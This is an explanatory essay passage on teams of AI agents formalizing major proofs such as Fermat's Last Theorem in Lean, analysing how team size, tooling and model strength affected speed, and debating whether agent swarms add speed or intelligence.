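Mathematics has the clearest tests of success, and the largest AI teams have worked on it. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. According to Anthropic, the work took 11 days, and the result had 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

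The first attempts failed because, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of all the theorems and their dependencies. An agent could look up which theorem to prove next without asking other agents or remembering the whole project. The same model had failed without this map, so better organization made the difference.

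Proofs suit this kind of teamwork because an agent can use a theorem without knowing how another agent proved it. Agents can even start on a theorem before others have proved the ones it relies on, which removes many of the waits that Amdahl's law describes. Lean also rejects faulty proofs, so agents don't have to trust each other's proofs.

Agents can't use Lean to find out in advance whether a statement they are trying to prove is false. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains that before agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and that this caught several false statements early. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote none of the mathematics.

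In a second experiment, a team of 1,000 agents, with one leading and 999 helping, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The agents used a general-purpose database instead of Prove2Me, and no researcher directed them. The new proof was a seventh as long as the first and took a third as many tokens.

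The two projects differed in more than team size, so they do not give a reliable estimate of β. If "dozens" means about 50, the second team was twenty times as large and finished about nine times as fast, for a β of about 0.74. But it also had a stronger model, 47 lemmas (supporting results) that the first team had proved, and a list of 60 statements that marked out the route to the theorem. All three would have helped a team of any size.

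The token counts also suggest that the additional agents contributed less than the ninefold speed-up implies. The larger team wrote only about three times as many tokens per hour as the first team. The rest of the speed-up came from the larger team needing a third as many tokens, which the stronger model and the supplied lemmas might explain. The larger team had twenty times as many agents, but each wrote about a seventh as much per hour, perhaps because many were waiting for tasks or for Lean to check their work. To measure β properly, Anthropic would have to give teams of different sizes the same model and starting material.

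The longest of these proofs is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published work were minor, but 34 were more noteworthy and needed to be resolved.

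Like the engineers of the Apollo program, these teams started with the most basic questions already answered. Mathematicians had published both proofs, so the agents knew the general approach and that it worked. A team looking for an unknown proof might spend most of its time on ideas that fail, and couldn't divide the work as neatly until someone found the right approach.

### More speed or more intelligence

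The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that swarms of AI agents add speed more than intelligence. Most of the evidence from AI teams fits this view. The Fermat teams proved a known theorem quickly, and 30 copies in a debate had little more to say than one. A single copy with all the facts made better decisions than a group of copies that had to share them.

The strongest experimental evidence against Naam comes from Park and colleagues. Teams of five copies often solved a game that single copies never solved in 64 attempts, and the packing team beat the record by combining ideas from three of its members. If we judge intelligence by what a system can solve, these teams were more intelligent than their members. But so far, such results are limited to a few problems with clear feedback.

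Another reply is that speed can lead to intelligence. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. If teams of AI agents speed up research, a smarter model can arrive sooner, and every future team can use copies of it. But METR's estimate covers all help from AI, so it doesn't show how much large teams contributed.

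The research organization Epoch AI argues that developers will train AI agents to cooperate, which would make today's teams a poor guide to later ones. Sonnet 5 succeeded at sharing files and Mythos 5 at sharing facts, which shows that teamwork can improve quickly from one model to the next, whether or not developers trained for it. Training could teach agents to share information that other agents lack. But it can't remove the need to do some steps in sequence, and agents that all receive the same training may keep making the same mistakes.
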